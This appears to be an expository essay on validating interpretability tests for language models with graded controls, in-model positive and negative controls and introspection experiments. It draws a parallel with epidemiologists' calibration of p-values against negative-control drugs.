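Spectrum bias is less of a problem when a study reports its results by difficulty. A doctor who knows both figures, 95% and 40%, can calculate the sensitivity for any known mix of patients. If the mix is unknown, the sensitivity still lies between the two figures.

Graded controls give the same information about a concept test. Suppose a test with a 5% false-positive rate detects a planted variable in 19 of 20 networks when the variable is strong, but in only 4 of 20 when it is weak. Suppose also that the experimenter starts with a 0.2 probability that the target has the concept. A negative result lowers that probability to 0.013 if the concept, when present, would be strong, but only to 0.17 if it would be weak.

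Graded controls test a method only on the properties that the experimenter varied, so a series that changes only a concept's strength doesn't show what happens when the concept becomes rarer, less linear or more entangled with others. In Chanin's audit, one autoencoder score tracked true quality closely under some settings of the synthetic data and not at all under others. A graded series should therefore vary frequency, linearity and overlap as well as strength, preferably in combination.

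Some conclusions hold even if error rates measured on small models don't carry over to large ones. If a test misses planted concepts that are easier than natural ones in every relevant way, researchers can reject it at once, as the makers of the synthetic benchmarks argued. Similarly, non-linear alignment maps falsely detected an algorithm in untrained Pythia models, which have real language-model architectures. A positive result from the same procedure on a larger model therefore needs other support, whatever its exact error rate there.

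### Controls inside the large model

An experimenter can also place controls in the target model itself, so that the architecture, size and training data match and only the concept differs.

*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* examines whether the refusal direction in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct lies in the moral subspace. The researchers measure the decision to refuse at the last position before the model begins its answer, so they first tested the method there on directions already known to be moral, leaving each one out of the subspace in turn. These directions scored 0.40 to 0.47, below the 95th percentile for random directions (0.557), so a low score for refusal at this position could not show that moral content was absent.

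This is probably because activations at this position vary along only about 15 effective dimensions. In a space of 14.7 dimensions, a random direction has on average 3/14.7 of its squared length in any given three-dimensional subspace, which corresponds to a score of about √(3/14.7) = 0.45. The known moral directions therefore looked like typical random ones. At the words of the request, where activations vary along many more dimensions, the known directions stood out from random ones, as they should.

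The check has to be repeated for each model. At the corresponding position in GPT-OSS-20B, which is about equally narrow, known moral directions scored 0.53 against a null of 0.48, so the measurement passed. All this evidence comes from one research programme, and the paper acknowledges that it can report only failures that someone caught.

The amino-acid entries in Boltz-1 are also controls inside the target, because what they respond to can be checked against the protein sequences. In an early version of the experiment, the judge scored 0.17 on them, about chance, because its answers were limited to 16 tokens and the program reading them often misread them. Raising the limit to 512 tokens lifted the score to 0.97. Jedryszek and Crook built these controls only because every entry in a pilot had scored suspiciously close to chance. They write that without the controls, the result would have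 looked the same as one from a network with no interpretable entries.

The fault also depended on which model was the judge. With the 16-token limit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.17 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.13, but Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.86 because it tended to reply with just a number, which the program could read. An experimenter who had validated the procedure with Opus and then switched to Sonnet would have relied on a sensitivity estimate that no longer applied.

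In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) used further training to create a positive control. Ferrara asked eight language models whether their internal activations had just been altered. The largest experiment used 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered runs on two of the models. The answers separated the two kinds of run with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.5007, where guessing gives 0.5. This could mean that the models can't report such changes or that the procedure can't detect a report. Ferrara therefore trained a copy of one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to report alterations made with 400 random directions, and tested it on 100 new ones. It reported all 100 alterations and raised no false alarms in 100 unaltered runs. Linear probes on the two original models could also tell altered from unaltered activations, with accuracies of 95.8% and 75.0%, so the activations contained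 the information needed to answer correctly.

The trained copy's results show that the procedure is not broken, but they come from a single model and an easy case. That model was trained to report the information in a yes-or-no answer, which is what the procedure scores. The original Qwen model gave the same answer in every run that could be scored, but it stated lower confidence after an alteration. Its stated confidence separated altered from unaltered runs with an area under the ROC curve of 0.647. Testing only the yes-or-no answers missed this signal, and testing the trained copy could not have revealed that problem.

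Negative controls inside a model can also be hard to match. Ferrara wanted to compare each alteration with a random one that disturbed the model's output equally, because a random change of the same size usually disturbs it less. The random alteration came within about 1% of the intended disturbance for Qwen but was about 40% too strong for Mistral. For the other six models, Ferrara matched only the size of the alteration.

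These language models have at most about 20 billion parameters. Repeating such checks on a frontier model requires access to its activations, and sometimes permission to train it further, which usually only its developer has. Even then, the most readily available controls are concepts that are easy to verify, so spectrum bias remains a concern.

### How epidemiologists calibrate their p-values

Researchers who look for drug side effects in medical records face a similar problem. Patients who take a drug differ from those who don't, and statistical adjustment may not remove all the resulting bias. A larger database reduces random error but not this bias, just as probing more positions in one network doesn't make up for having too few networks.

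Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2014), in *Interpreting observational studies*, measured bias with negative controls, drugs that, as far as anyone knows, do not cause the outcome. They applied three published study designs to these drugs. About 5% should have given a significant result at the usual threshold, but 17 of 34 did with one design and 33 of 46 with each of the other two.

Schuemie and colleagues then used the controls to build a more realistic null distribution. Let *y* be the logarithm of a drug's estimated odds ratio and *s* its standard error, and let the biases of the negative controls have mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. The calibrated p-value compares *y* with a normal distribution that has mean *μ* and variance *σ*² + *s*². In one design, the antidepressant sertraline appeared to multiply the odds of bleeding in the upper gut by 2.2, with p < 0.001, so *y* = ln 2.2 =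 0.79. But *μ* was 0.90, so a drug with no effect typically appeared to multiply the odds by e^0.90, or about 2.5. Sertraline's calibrated p-value was 0.71. When they calibrated each negative control using the others, only 2 of 34, 5 of 46 and 3 of 46 remained significant.

Calibration against negative controls is still in use. In *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases*, ten of 22 negative controls passed the study's significance threshold before calibration and none did afterwards. The absence of false positives after calibration is weaker evidence for the method than it seems, because the null distribution was estimated from the same 22 controls.

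Negative controls can't show how well a study estimates a real effect, and good positive controls are scarce because the true size of a known side effect is seldom certain and doctors change their behaviour once they know about a danger. In *Empirical confidence interval calibration for population-level effect estimation studies* (2018), Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues therefore made positive controls from negative ones. For example, they were confident that the blood thinner dabigatran doesn't cause ingrown nails. If *n* patients developed one while taking it, adding *n* simulated cases doubles the risk. They created effects of 1.5, 2 and 4 times the original risk. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect for 6% to 88% of controls before calibration, depending on the study and the size of the effect, and for 91% to 100% afterwards.

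These synthetic controls have the same weakness as planted concepts. The researchers assigned the simulated cases to patients whose records made the outcome likely, which preserves bias from recorded causes but not from unrecorded ones. The controls may therefore be less biased than real side effects, and Schuemie and colleagues acknowledge that calibration may underestimate the error as a result.

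Calibration also assumes that errors measured on controls transfer to the new case. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* formally states that the bias in the new estimate must be exchangeable with the biases of the negative controls. Likewise, a target model must be exchangeable with its null models.

In *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios*, Hwang, Quiroz and Gallego (2022) simulated what happens when this assumption fails. In one scenario, an unmeasured factor biased the estimate of interest, and the uncalibrated 95% intervals contained the true effect only 31% of the time.

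| Negative controls | Intervals containing the true effect |
|---|---|
| No calibration | 31% |
| Five, all affected by the factor equally | 79% |
| Five, affected by the factor to varying degrees | 91% |
| Five, unaffected by the factor | 36% |

Using 30 unaffected controls instead of five added only about one percentage point, so adding more unsuitable controls doesn't make up for a lack of suitable ones. Suitable controls didn't always help, though. In another scenario, where the analysis left out an interaction between two factors, calibration with perfectly matched controls lowered the figure from 96% to 87%.

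An experimenter could calibrate a concept test in the same way, by scoring many concepts that the large model lacks and using those scores as the null distribution. In 2014, however, Schuemie and colleagues warned that a completely random variable makes a poor negative control because it carries none of the bias that a real one would. In a study of diet, for example, other foods are suitable controls, whereas the last digit of a person's postcode is not. Random labels on a probing task are more like the postcode digit. A better null would use meaningful concepts that are about as frequent as the one under test and as entangled with other features. Schuemie and colleagues also insisted on repeating the calibration for every database, even when the study design stays the same, which here would mean repeating it for every model.

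The hard part is finding concepts that the model lacks. Epidemiologists can consult drug labels and decades of medical literature to choose their negative controls, but there is no such record of what a language model trained on much of the internet failed to learn. Some of the chosen concepts would probably be present in the model. A few such mistakes may do little harm, as Schuemie and colleagues argued about their own controls. *The Fine Art of Tolerance* (Zhang, 2025) addresses calibration when only some of the negative controls are valid.
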